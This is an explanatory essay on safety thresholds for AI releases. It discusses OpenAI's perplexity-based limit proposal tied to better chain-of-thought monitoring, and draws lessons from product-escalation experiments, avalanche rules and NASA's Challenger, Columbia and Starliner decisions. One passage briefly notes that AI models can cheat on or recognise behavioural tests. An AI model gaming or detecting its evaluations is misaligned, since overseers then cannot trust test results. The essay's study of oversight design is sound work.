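Tests of particular abilities become less useful over time, so OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants developers to track a more general measure. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, he proposes shared limits based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Models learn to predict text in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, before developers teach them to follow instructions or reason at length.

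A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. If it gave probability *pᵢ* to the token that actually came next at position *i*, its log-perplexity over *N* tokens is

*L* = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ*.

Perplexity is *eᴸ*, and lower is better for both *L* and perplexity. If a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 to the correct tokens in a three-token text, their product is 0.1, and *L* is −ln(0.1)/3, or about 0.77.

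On OpenAI's main evaluation data, which come from its internal code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. When OpenAI upgraded to a model that scored about 0.76, it began to get groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. Assuming natural logarithms, the geometric mean of the probability given to the correct token is 37% at 0.99, 47% at 0.76, and 50% at about 0.69.

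He proposes that developers agree not to cross a limit, set by perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example of such a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Because the limit would apply to development, it would take effect earlier than a release threshold.

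The proposal has an indicator and an action, but lacks most of the other parts of a threshold. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki named no first limit or date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports that Reuters found he had not specified the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. These omissions are forgivable in an opening proposal to rivals, but developers could not yet use the proposal to decide anything.

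Pachocki himself lists four weaknesses, one of which is that developers can't easily compare scores because they use different data. They also divide text into tokens differently, which is one reason O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, rejects the measure. If two models predict a 1,000-byte text equally well, each with a total loss of 200, but one divides the text into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their log-perplexities are 0.80 and 1.00. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested in his reply dividing the loss by bytes instead of tokens, which removes the difference. According to thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Suleyman also published a score of 0.819 for Microsoft's MAI-2 Base, which is comparable with OpenAI's scores because Microsoft uses the same tokens and had access to the same test data. So companies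 can compare scores if they cooperate, but they would still need shared test text that none of them had trained on.

Another weakness is that nobody knows the lowest achievable score, which depends on how much of the text is inherently unpredictable. If a model improves from 0.76 to 0.70, it has removed 13% of the avoidable error if the floor is 0.30, but about 38% if the floor is 0.60. Pachocki expects small improvements in score near the floor to bring larger gains in ability, so it is hard to choose a safety margin without knowing where the floor is.

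Perplexity also doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. O'Shei points out that it can't show what an AI agent will do with access to another system, and he would rather test how models complete tasks and respect access limits in isolated environments. Those tests measure behaviour closer to the harm, but models can saturate, cheat on or recognise them. Perplexity is probably harder for a model to manipulate, because testers calculate it from the model's predictions of ordinary text, but nobody has shown that manipulating it is impossible.

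The most serious weakness is that perplexity misses progress made after pretraining. Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. Thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart, and attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period to later stages of training. A limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 might therefore have allowed all of that progress. Toby Ord, a philosopher, suspects the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact of measurement, but thezvi doubts this. Limits on training compute also miss some progress, because developers can improve a model's results by using more computing power when it answers.

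Cotra welcomed perplexity as a natural measure to track and limit. Another METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, thought it much better than compute alone, since more efficient training can produce a better model with the same compute. Thezvi supports publishing the scores and cares most, at first, about how they change within one developer's family of models. Tracking those changes seems the best use of perplexity for now. A sharp fall could trigger a requirement to run a full set of tests before using the model, even internally, without anyone having to predict which new ability to expect. Perplexity could not settle the release decision, because a pretrained model's score is the same whether the developer later adds strong safeguards or none.

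## Experiments on rules set in advance

A well-designed threshold does little good if people ignore it. Researchers have tested whether people obey such limits, mostly in business exercises about new products that are selling badly. In some experiments a limit made people more willing to stop, but in others it made them more willing to carry on.

### Why people carry on

Escalation of commitment is continuing a course of action despite evidence that it is failing. Staw (1981), in *The Escalation of Commitment To a Course of Action*, described how each loss can become a reason to invest more, because a larger commitment may recover the loss. A common explanation is self-justification, since stopping means admitting that the earlier money and effort achieved nothing. Brockner (1992), in *The Escalation of Commitment to a Failing Course of Action*, reviewed several rival explanations and evidence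 that self-justification accounts for at least part of the behaviour.

Carrying on with a disappointing project can be sensible, though. Suppose a company planned to spend 100 on a product, has spent 90, and now expects to earn only 40 from it. It would not start the project today at a cost of 100, but it should finish, because the 90 is already spent and another 10 will bring in 40.

This argument doesn't make a nearly finished AI model safer to release. In the expected-cost rule, *p* × *H* is the same whether the developer spent a million dollars on training or a billion. A large investment can raise *D*, because an expensive model earns nothing before its release, but the money already spent should not otherwise affect the decision.

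### Limits that helped

Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared several ways of making people respond to bad news about a losing project. The three that worked best were setting minimum targets in advance and changing policy if the project missed them, making a bad outcome less threatening to the people responsible, and judging those people on how they made the decision instead of how it turned out. An AI developer could combine all three, for example by setting a limit in advance, promising the launch team that a hold won't count against them, and reviewing the quality of their reasoning whether or not the launch goes well.

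Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, ran controlled experiments in which senior executives showed a strong bias towards keeping failing products. The researchers then tried five decision aids. Neither better information nor committing at launch to a decision rule they had written themselves reduced the executives' bias much. Committing to a rule that already existed worked better, and bringing in a new person to make the decision worked slightly better still, but no aid removed the bias completely.

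The weak effect of better information matters for AI release decisions because developers usually respond to a worrying result by running more tests. More tests can help when nobody knows how dangerous a model is, but they will do less for a team that already has a bad result and wants to launch anyway.

### A floor that made stopping less likely

Liang (2021) found in *The goal is attainable* that a limit can backfire. In the first of two experiments, 128 MBA students with an average of 8.6 years of work experience read about a company that makes emission valves for cars. About half played a product manager who decided whether to launch a new valve and then managed it for two years. The others took over a valve someone else had launched. Some students in each group also learned that the valve's market share had to be at least 25%.

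All the students then saw the same results. The valve had won 25.25% of the market after one year but only 23.75% after two, because a few small rivals had cut their prices. Its share was now below the floor, yet students who had been given the floor were more likely to keep the valve than students who hadn't.

The second experiment, with 129 students, used the same case with worse sales. The floor was 10%, the result was 9.5%, and the instructions explicitly said to end the project if the result fell below the floor.

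| Students who chose to continue | 25% floor, 23.75% result | No floor, 23.75% result | 10% floor, 9.5% result | No floor, 9.5% result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launched the valve themselves | 76.7% | 66.7% | 65% | 60% |
| Took over somebody else's valve | 68.8% | 35.5% | 56% | 25% |
| All | 72.6% | 50.8% | 60% | 42.9% |

The floor had little effect on students who had launched the valve themselves, and the differences among them could easily be due to chance. It roughly doubled continuation among the newcomers. Without a floor, the newcomers were much more willing to stop than the original managers, as escalation research usually finds. The floor removed most of that advantage.

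Liang's explanation is that people come to treat a floor as a goal. People try harder as they get close to a goal, an effect that psychologists first observed in rats, which ran faster through a maze as they approached the end. Students with no floor compared the valve's sales with the company's original ambitions and saw a failure, while students with a floor saw a product that had nearly reached it. On a nine-point scale of how bad the valve's performance was, students with a floor rated it 4.2 on average and the others 5.0. Students with a floor also thought the company's objective was more attainable.

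Students may also have taken the floor as information about what the company could tolerate. If a company says it can accept a 25% share, then 23.75% is presumably not a disaster, and a student could reasonably conclude that the valve was worth another year. This explanation is harder to defend for the second experiment, where the rule required stopping and 60% of the students who had read it continued anyway.

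Neither experiment included a result far below the floor, so Liang could not show that nearness to the floor caused the effect, or say how near a result has to be to produce it. In the second experiment, the overall difference was only marginally significant. Its percentages and test statistics also fit a sample of 94 students, although 121 should have remained after Liang excluded those who had declined to launch.

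### What could reconcile the findings

Boulding and colleagues' results suggest that it matters who sets the rule. A team that writes its own limit can pick one it expects to meet, and can later decide that it meant something slightly different. A rule set by someone else is harder to reinterpret, at least if the team has no say over its wording.

But Liang's floor also came from outside, and Liang adapted the valve case partly from Boulding and colleagues' materials. One difference is that the executives in Boulding and colleagues' study committed to the rule before the results came in, while Liang's students only read that it existed. If that explains the conflict, the people who will make the decision should have to agree to the threshold beforehand, preferably in writing, because publishing it isn't enough.

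How close the result is to the threshold could also matter. In both of Liang's experiments the valve fell short of its floor by 5%, which many people would call close enough. A clear failure leaves less room for that judgment. But developers most need a rule for close results, since it is easy to decide to hold a model that passes 95 of 100 hacking tasks when the limit is 50. To avoid arguing on the day about what "close" means, a developer could decide in advance what to do with a score of, say, 45 to 55. It might require a larger test with new tasks and keep the model inside the company until the results are in.

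Who makes the decision also seems to matter, but bringing in someone new helps less than it first appears. New people did well in Boulding and colleagues' experiments, and in Liang's when there was no floor. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989), in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, tested the idea in a working organisation instead of a classroom and found only conditional support for separating the first decision from later ones. A new person has no earlier choice to defend, but may still find a near miss encouraging.

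On balance, the best option seems to be a rule set by outsiders, accepted by the decision-makers, and applied by someone who did not build the model. Amazon and OpenAI don't obviously work this way, since their own leaders make the final decision.

### How projects get through the gates

Many companies develop products through a stage-gate process, in which they divide the work into phases and review the project at a "gate" before paying for the next phase. This lets them stop a weak project before spending much on it. In *Stage-Gate Escalation*, Klingebiel and Esser (2020) studied how the phone maker Sony Ericsson allocated money under such a process and found that commitment to projects could still escalate.

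At the early gates, nobody knew enough to show that a project's business case was wrong. Better information came later, but by then people were concentrating on finishing the product, which discouraged them from updating the case. When somebody did revise a case downwards, the project got more attention from the organisation, which seemed to make the company less likely to stop it. Klingebiel and Esser found the same three patterns in data from a second company.

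The third pattern also has innocent explanations. Managers may revise the case mainly for projects they think they can save, in which case the attention isn't what keeps them going. Extra attention can also fix a real problem.

AI development follows a similar pattern. Before training, a developer can't demonstrate that the finished model will be dangerous. By the time tests could demonstrate it, staff are preparing a launch. If a test result is bad, senior people get involved, and they may ask how to get the model released instead of whether to release it. This is an argument for limits that take effect during training, when the developer has less to give up.

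Novelty may make stopping even harder. In the experiment reported in *Are Really New Product Development Projects Harder to Shut Down?*, managers received market-share and profit objectives at the start, then saw results that fell further below those objectives at each stage. They were more willing to continue with an innovative product than with a minor extension of an existing line, even though the figures for both were identical. People can hope that a new product will eventually find its market, and a developer may have a similar hope for a model with unprecedented abilities.

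Behrens and Ernst (2014), in *What Keeps Managers Away from a Losing Course of Action?*, gave 137 research and development managers a stage-gate task with probable and growing losses. Visual decision aids and advice from a consultant each made the managers less likely to keep funding the project. Using both worked best, and the combination was more effective before the product went on sale than afterwards. That would favour AI developers bringing in outside evaluators before a launch, though selling a product and releasing a model are different enough that the timing effect might not carry over.

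### Two waivers at BP

A waiver is a formal decision to let a project through a gate although it hasn't met a stated criterion. NASA has also used waivers for launches. For *Assessment of Back-Up Plan, Delay, and Waiver Options at Project Gate Reviews* (2017), Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar worked with BP on two such decisions in the expansion of Thunder Horse, BP's largest production platform in the Gulf of Mexico. In both cases a piece of equipment had not finished a required test when the project reached the gate.

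The first was a tool for inspecting the inside of pipelines of two different widths. The team could ask for a waiver and finish the tool during the next phase, switch to two separate tools, or delay the project until the test was done. A three-month delay would cost $25 million, and two tools would cost at least $17 million. The waiver required $5 million of further development, and another $19.5 million if that development failed. The project managers put the chance of failure at 30%, so the waiver's expected cost was about $11 million. The team got the waiver, and the tool passed the test within two quarters.

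The second was an underwater module for controlling chemical injection valves. Finishing it would cost $2.1 million. If it failed, the company would face $10 million of rework and a delay costing $25 million. A proven alternative would cost $5.8 million, and the team was certain that it would work. If the chance that the new module fails is *q*, the waiver is the cheaper choice when

2.1 + 35*q* < 5.8,

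so *q* has to be below about 11%. The project managers put it at 50%, which makes the expected cost of the waiver $19.6 million. The technology specialists put it at 20%, which makes it $9.1 million. Both groups' own estimates favoured the proven module, but the team applied for a waiver and got it.

When Olechowski and colleagues asked why, they found that the team was managing the budget for its current phase, in which the new module was cheaper, and gave too little weight to the later cost of failure. The team also believed that the new module provided more backup if something broke. That could have been a good reason, but it appeared in neither the waiver application nor the team's decision papers.

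Two cases from one project can't show how often companies misuse waivers, and the first waiver looks sensible. But they do show how a written application can help. If the second application had required the team to multiply the chance of failure by its cost, somebody would probably have noticed the problem. Olechowski and colleagues also describe a waiver with a fixed date for a second review, which neither BP team considered. An AI developer that hasn't finished a test could use this kind of waiver to release a model to a small group of users, then withdraw it on a set date if the test still isn't finished. This would work much better for harms that the developer can detect and undo than for those it can't.

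### Formulas and experts

A threshold also replaces a discussion with a calculation, so it matters how accurate calculations are compared with experts. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined the results of studies on human health and behaviour that compared the two. A mechanical prediction uses a formula or statistical rule to combine the evidence, so the same evidence always gives the same answer, while a clinical prediction relies on a person to weigh the evidence. Mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average, and were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

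So in more than half of the studies, the formula had no substantial advantage. But a formula is usually cheaper than an expert, and its results aren't affected by fatigue or a launch date. Those are good reasons to prefer it if it is about as accurate.

However, the comparison makes AI thresholds look more reliable than they are. Statistical rules in health can draw on many past patients whose outcomes are known, but nobody has a similarly large record of AI releases and the severe harms that followed. The cut-off of 50 hacking tasks in the earlier example is an expert's guess. A threshold can make that guess consistent and protect it from last-minute pressure, but can't make it as accurate as a formula fitted to real outcomes. Experts are also still needed to choose what to measure and to notice when a test has broken down, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol.

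### Avalanche rules and their price

Researchers have used accident records to test the kind of simple rules that McCammon wanted skiers to follow. McCammon and Hägeli (2004), in *Comparing Avalanche Decision Frameworks Using Accident Data from the United States*, examined 33 years of accidents and estimated how many each of five methods would have prevented if the victims had obeyed it. Four of the methods were European frameworks, and the fifth counted obvious clues, such as recent avalanches and cracking snow.

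They also scored each method on ease of use and on mobility, the range of terrain it leaves open. When they combined the three scores, the count of obvious clues scored best in the most cases. The methods would have protected trained and untrained parties about equally well. But most did poorly when the avalanche hazard was low or moderate, which is when about 20% of the accidents happened.

*Avalanche Accident Risk Reduction Tools in a North American Context* (Uttl, McDouall and colleagues, 2012) argues that this line of research greatly overstated what the rules could do. Many accident reports don't record whether a given clue was present. McCammon and Hägeli had dropped every accident with a missing entry, which left 252 of 751 for the obvious-clues rule and only 115 for another. Uttl and colleagues argue that a missing entry usually means the clue was absent. On that assumption, they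 examined more than 1,000 American and Canadian accidents and found that the obvious-clues rule would have prevented 14%, compared with the 77% McCammon and Hägeli had claimed.

The truth may lie between the two, since a rescuer can easily fail to record a clue that was there. The cut-off may also matter. The version that Uttl and colleagues tested advises against a slope only if at least five of seven clues are present, while McCammon found at least three in almost three-quarters of accidents. A rule that stopped people at three clues would prevent more accidents but forbid many more trips.

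Uttl and colleagues illustrate the loss from forgone trips with a joke safety tool. A skier tosses seven coins and stays at home if more than four land heads. The chance of that is 29/128, or about 23%, so the tool would "prevent" about 23% of accidents, but also about 23% of all trips, including safe ones.

A rule is therefore useful only if it stops a larger share of the accidents than of the trips. Suppose it would have stopped a share *a* of accidents and forbids a share *b* of all trips. The trips it forbids are then more dangerous than the trips it allows by a factor of

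(*a*/*b*) ÷ ((1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*)).

If a rule stops 75% of accidents and forbids 25% of trips, the forbidden trips are nine times as dangerous as the others. If it forbids 75% of trips, they are no more dangerous than the others, and the rule is no better than forbidding trips at random. Uttl and colleagues estimate that a beginner's rule based on the slope angle and the official hazard rating would have prevented 75% of accidents. It would also have kept people off avalanche terrain for most of the Canadian winter. Accident records alone don't show *b*, the share of trips a rule forbids.

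AI developers have the same gap in their evidence. A threshold that would have held back every known bad release could still be worthless if it would also have held back nearly every good one. Developers could check this by applying a proposed threshold to all of their past models and counting how many it would have held back.

The avalanche rules also produced conflicting results. Two versions of the Canadian card that used the obvious clues gave danger scores with a correlation of 0.80, but the correlation fell to 0.48 when Uttl and colleagues reduced each score to go or no-go. Two rules can give a slope similar danger scores and still lead to opposite decisions near the cut-off. Two AI developers who reach different decisions about similar models may therefore still largely agree about the danger.

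### From failing products to safety

None of the experiments on stopping rules involved a decision about whether a system was safe to release. In most of them, participants made decisions about an imaginary product with imaginary money. The percentages probably don't carry over to AI release decisions, but the tendency to defend one's own earlier choices probably does, since AI developers have far more invested in a model than participants had in an imaginary product.

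Participants in the product experiments were asked to give up on a project, while a release threshold usually means waiting or restricting access. If Simonson and Staw are right that people respond better to bad news when it is less threatening, a six-week hold should meet less resistance than a cancellation. But a developer may never see the harm from a mistaken release, whereas a manager who keeps a failing product eventually sees the losses in the company's accounts.

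Liang's result probably applies more directly to safeguards than to dangerous abilities. A market-share floor is something people try to reach, and so is a requirement that a model's safeguards block 99% of dangerous requests. A team that has reached 98.5% may well feel that it has nearly succeeded, although the model still answers 50% more of those requests than the limit allows. A limit on dangerous ability, by contrast, is something the developer is supposed to stay below. A team whose model scores 52 against a limit of 50 might see that as almost safe or be alarmed to have crossed the line, and no experiment has tested which reaction is more likely.

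The product studies also count stopping as the right answer, because the researchers designed the product to fail. The studies therefore can't show how often the same rule would have stopped a good product.

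## Launch criteria and waivers in spaceflight

NASA has set launch limits in advance for decades, and astronauts' lives depend on them. It had elaborate rules when it lost the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, and investigators later documented in detail how people had used them. NASA had repeatedly waived one limit, applied another to the wrong temperature, and never set one for the temperature of the joint that failed.

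### How NASA approved a shuttle launch

Approval began with the contractors, who certified in writing that their parts of the shuttle were ready. NASA's project managers reviewed these certificates and added their own endorsements for the programme manager. About two weeks before launch, the head of space flight at headquarters chaired the final flight readiness review. A management team took charge 48 hours before launch and met the day before launch to review open problems and the weather.

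NASA also had launch commit criteria, written limits on conditions at launch. Some were only advisory. For example, if the sea was too rough for ships to recover the boosters, managers had to discuss it but could still launch. Managers also asked the people responsible for the shuttle's systems whether they knew of any reason to hold the launch.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission after its chairman, described the process this way in 1986. The process depended on people at each level reporting serious problems to the level above, and the Commission found that this reporting broke down.

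### How damage became acceptable

The shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters were stacks of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings in each joint between segments kept hot gas from escaping, with the second ring as a backup. Morton Thiokol built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed the work. In a 1977 test the joint opened slightly under pressure when it should have closed, which meant that the second ring might lose contact with the metal.

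In December 1982 Marshall accepted that the joint's second ring was not a reliable backup, which meant the joint broke a programme rule that such systems must be able to survive a failure. NASA waived the rule in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Two officials said the waiver was meant to let that launch go ahead, but the man who signed it denied any connection. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that Thiokol and Marshall continued to cite the backup ring as a reason for confidence after the waiver.

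Nobody had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings in the space shuttle's booster joints. When rings came back eroded, engineers calculated how much erosion a joint could survive. After a flight in February 1984, NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center recorded a maximum possible erosion of 0.090 inches and noted that a ring had sealed in the laboratory with 0.095 inches missing. The safety margin was less than 6%, but Marshall concluded that the damage was no reason to hold later launches. In April 1985, a ring in a booster's nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches, almost twice the supposed maximum, and never sealed. The joint's second ring also eroded, but it held.

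NASA's leak test of the joints probably made the damage more common. Technicians pumped air between the two rings, which could blow holes in the putty that shielded the rings from hot gas. When NASA raised the test pressure on the nozzle joint from 50 to 100 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56%. At 200 pounds per square inch, it rose to 88%. Thiokol and NASA knew about this side effect but accepted it because a higher-pressure test was better at showing whether a ring could seal.

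### The launch constraint that NASA kept waiving

In July 1985, after the nozzle ring failed, Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint. Under Marshall's rules, such a problem should have stopped launches until somebody fixed it or showed that it wouldn't recur. But Mulloy also had the authority to waive the constraint, and he did so for six launches in a row. When asked what a constraint meant to him, he said he had to present the latest data at the readiness review and check that earlier reasoning still held.

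The people who ran the final reviews did not know about the constraint, although NASA's rules required Marshall to report it to the programme manager. Thiokol then asked Marshall to close the problem in its tracking system, even though engineers were still looking for a solution. When the commissioners asked Thiokol's Brian Russell why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." The system listed the problem as closed on 23 January 1986, five days before Challenger's launch. Mulloy called that entry an error, and because of it no waiver was recorded for the flight.

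A written waiver with an expiry date, approved by someone outside the booster project, would have made this much harder, but it might not have saved Challenger. The constraint covered the nozzle joint, and the joint that failed was a field joint, which connects two segments of the booster. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, had warned in July 1985 that the same failure in a field joint could kill the crew. Sally Ride, an astronaut who sat on the Commission, asked Mulloy why he hadn't put a constraint on that joint too. He replied that the field joint's backup ring had not eroded, whereas the nozzle joint's had.

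### The limits on temperature

On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature in Florida could fall to 18°F (−8°C) overnight. Cold makes rubber stiffer and slower to fill a gap, and in flight an O-ring had to seal within a fraction of a second. In Thiokol's bench tests, an O-ring kept contact with the metal at 100°F, lost it for 2.4 seconds at 75°F, and had not regained it after ten minutes at 50°F.

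| Temperature | Value for Challenger's launch | Written limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average for the booster's solid fuel | 55°F | At least 40°F |
| Field joint | 31°F | None |
| Surface of the right booster, near the bottom | About 8°F | None |

Mulloy argued that the boosters were within their limit because the fuel was at 55°F. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, thought this was absurd. He said the large mass of fuel insulated itself so well that several hours at 100 degrees below zero would change its average temperature by only a few degrees. The fuel limit could be sensible for predicting how the fuel would burn, but managers could learn almost nothing from it about the rubber.

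On the morning of the Challenger launch, the ice crew measured a surface temperature of 8°F on the booster whose joint later failed. They didn't report it because no launch criterion covered surface temperature. The criteria set a minimum temperature of 31°F, and Gene Thomas, the launch director, testified that he would not have launched below 53°F if they had set that limit instead.

### The night before the launch

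Early in the evening, Thiokol suggested delaying the launch until noon or the afternoon. In a second teleconference at 8:45 p.m., Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended against launching until the O-rings reached 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was trying to create a new launch criterion on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights under the existing ones, and that NASA might be unable to launch under it until April.

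Mulloy had a point, because Thiokol had not calculated the temperature at which the seal would fail, and Boisjoly admitted that he couldn't put a number on his concern. But NASA could have postponed that one launch without settling on a permanent limit, and decided later what to do about the rest of the winter. The proposed limit of 53°F also had no safety margin, since the flight at that temperature had suffered some of the worst seal damage so far.

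Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about 30. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they saw nobody was listening. A senior manager then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers made the decision without the engineers. Lund later said they had been trying to prove the motor wouldn't work, the reverse of the usual burden of proof. Thiokol came back at 11 p.m. and recommended launching. When a Marshall manager asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, nobody spoke. Boisjoly said no one had polled him. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found, in its chapter on NASA's safety staff, that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference.

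Shortly afterwards, Mulloy telephoned the programme manager, Arnold Aldrich, to say that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes. He did not mention the O-rings. The sea conditions had crossed a written advisory limit, but there was no written limit for the joint temperature. The criteria had come to determine which problems managers reported as well as which ones stopped a launch. An AI developer whose written limits cover only hacking and biological weapons could make the same mistake if its teams report a marginal result in either area to its leaders but not a more serious danger they find elsewhere.

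### What the flight record could have shown

That night, managers looked for a link between temperature and damage to the field joints, but they considered only the seven flights that had such damage. Those flights, at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F, showed no obvious pattern, but including the flights without damage would have revealed one.

| Joint temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with damage |
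|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven damaged ones is

C(7, 4)/C(24, 4) = 35/10,626,

or about 1 in 300. That somewhat overstates the evidence, because a person who draws the line between warm and cold after seeing the data can make a pattern look stronger. Still, the managers made much the same mistake as people who study avalanche accidents without counting the safe trips. They had the missing flights in their own records, and a table like this one would have taken minutes to make.

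Engineers couldn't tell from the record what would happen at 31°F, 22 degrees colder than any previous flight. To predict that, they needed to understand how the seal worked.

### Feynman's objection to counting past flights

NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while its working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman pointed out that at the managers' rate NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

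Feynman's main objection went further than the rule of three, which limits what a clean record can prove, because the shuttle's record wasn't clean. The designers had not meant the O-rings to erode, so every eroded ring was a warning that engineers did not understand the joint. NASA counted the same flights as evidence of safety because the crews had come home. He compared this to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette.

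Officials also claimed a safety factor of three, because the hot gas had eroded a ring to only a third of the depth at which it would fail. Feynman compared the ring to a bridge built to carry three times its expected load. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the normal load, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam wasn't supposed to crack.

Feynman did not reject history as evidence. He used it to estimate the reliability of the shuttle's main engines, which had run for about 250,000 seconds in tests and flights, with roughly 16 serious failures. Thirteen of those came in the first half of that time and three in the second. It was therefore reasonable, he thought, to expect at least one new surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. A mission used each engine for about 500 seconds, so that comes to

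500/250,000 = 1/500

per engine per mission. What matters is that he counted the troubles as well as the disasters. An AI developer could likewise count the times its safeguards failed in tests and use, rather than the launches that ended without a catastrophe.

Feynman's best example of a threshold weakening over time also came from the engines. The original rule was roughly that a part could fly for half as long as two samples had run without failing. Engineers then found cracks in the turbine blades of a fuel pump, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. The rule would have set the limit at about 690 seconds, but NASA set it at 1,375. It justified this by citing one turbine that had run for 3,800 seconds without cracks, although two others that had run at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them. NASA then stopped counting a crack as a failure unless the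 blade broke. No blade had broken, so the cracks became what Feynman called "merely a maintenance problem".

He conceded that this might be true, because a crack could grow slowly enough for inspectors to find it in time. But NASA had changed its definition of failure after parts had failed under the old one, so it could keep saying it met its criteria.

### Did anyone break the rules?

The sociologist Diane Vaughan made normalisation of deviance a standard explanation of the accident in her book *The Challenger Launch Decision*. She set out to learn whether it was a case of misconduct, which she defined as requiring rule violations, and studied the three most controversial violations in depth. According to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, the explanation she reached was subtler and challenged some of the conclusions she had expected to confirm. In her account, people largely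 worked within NASA's procedures, and each decision to accept a little more damage seemed reasonable given the one before.

The O-ring record supports much of Vaughan's account. NASA's procedures allowed waivers, and Mulloy said openly he had granted them. Engineers at NASA and Morton Thiokol ran tests and wrote reports on the erosion. If she is right, punishing rule-breakers would have done little good, because most people involved thought they were following the rules.

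The Commission was harsher. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, it found that managers there and at Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous and failed to tell senior officials. Marshall does seem to have broken at least one rule, since it never reported the launch constraint to the programme manager. Nor had everyone come to see the damage as normal. Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, began a report in October 1985 with the word "HELP!" He believed that Thiokol should stop shipping motors until it had fixed the joint, but later admitted that he had not told the right people.

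Both accounts can be partly true. Gradual acceptance explains how experienced managers could become comfortable with burnt seals, but not why nobody outside Marshall heard about the constraint.

### Columbia and the near misses NASA recorded

NASA came to treat foam strikes on the shuttle, like the cracked turbine blades, as a maintenance matter rather than a breach of requirements. A piece of foam hit Columbia during its last launch, and the damage destroyed the orbiter as it re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February 2003, killing the crew. Foam had struck on at least seven earlier launches without causing a disaster, as BYU News reports, and NASA had counted these near misses as successes. The accident investigation board blamed NASA's safety climate for this and wrote that the agency had "conflicting goals of cost, schedule, and safety. Safety lost out."

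A threshold for foam strikes would have achieved little if NASA could reclassify a strike as routine. Such thresholds need a fixed definition of what counts as crossing them, and the people who want to launch shouldn't be able to change that definition between flights.

A study of uncrewed NASA missions by Peter Madsen, Robin Dillon and a NASA colleague linked a poor safety climate to fewer reported near misses. It also found that recognition of near misses improved when leaders stressed a project's importance, which is a little surprising, since one might expect people to hide problems on an important project. Both results come from past records rather than an experiment, so something else that changed at NASA could explain them.

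Aldrich testified that the booster project had not classified O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it never entered the log that his office reviewed after each flight. But recognizing a problem isn't enough to stop flights, since Marshall and Thiokol knew a great deal about the erosion and kept flying.

### Starliner comes home empty

On 5 June 2024, Boeing's Starliner capsule launched with a crew for the first time, taking Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the International Space Station. Several thrusters failed on the approach, which made it harder to steer and dock. After months of deliberation, NASA and Boeing brought the capsule back without its crew, according to Michigan Public (2026). Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA, Boeing address findings from Starliner crewed flight test investigation* (2026) reports that the capsule's flight, planned for 8 to 14 days, lasted 93. The astronauts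 came home in a SpaceX capsule about nine months after their launch.

NASA had to judge Starliner's thrusters on what it knew beforehand, so the capsule's safe return doesn't make the decision to keep the astronauts off it a needless hold. A crew on board might well have survived, but NASA had an alternative that the Challenger team lacked, because another company's capsule could bring the astronauts home.

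The decision to launch looks worse. A 311-page investigation, dated November 2025 according to Space & Defense's *NASA Releases Report on Starliner Crewed Flight Test Investigation*, found hardware failures, cultural problems and gaps in qualification (the testing that shows whether equipment can do its job). NASA published it in February 2026. It also found weaknesses in NASA's oversight model, according to Wattles, in *NASA designates botched Boeing Starliner test flight a ‘Type A mishap’*. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said the aim of having two companies able to carry crews had influenced engineering and operational decisions, according to Particle.news' *NASA Releases Starliner Test Findings, Declares Type A Mishap*. That aim was thus part of the reason NASA had wanted Starliner to succeed, although having another capsule also made it easier to hold Starliner back.

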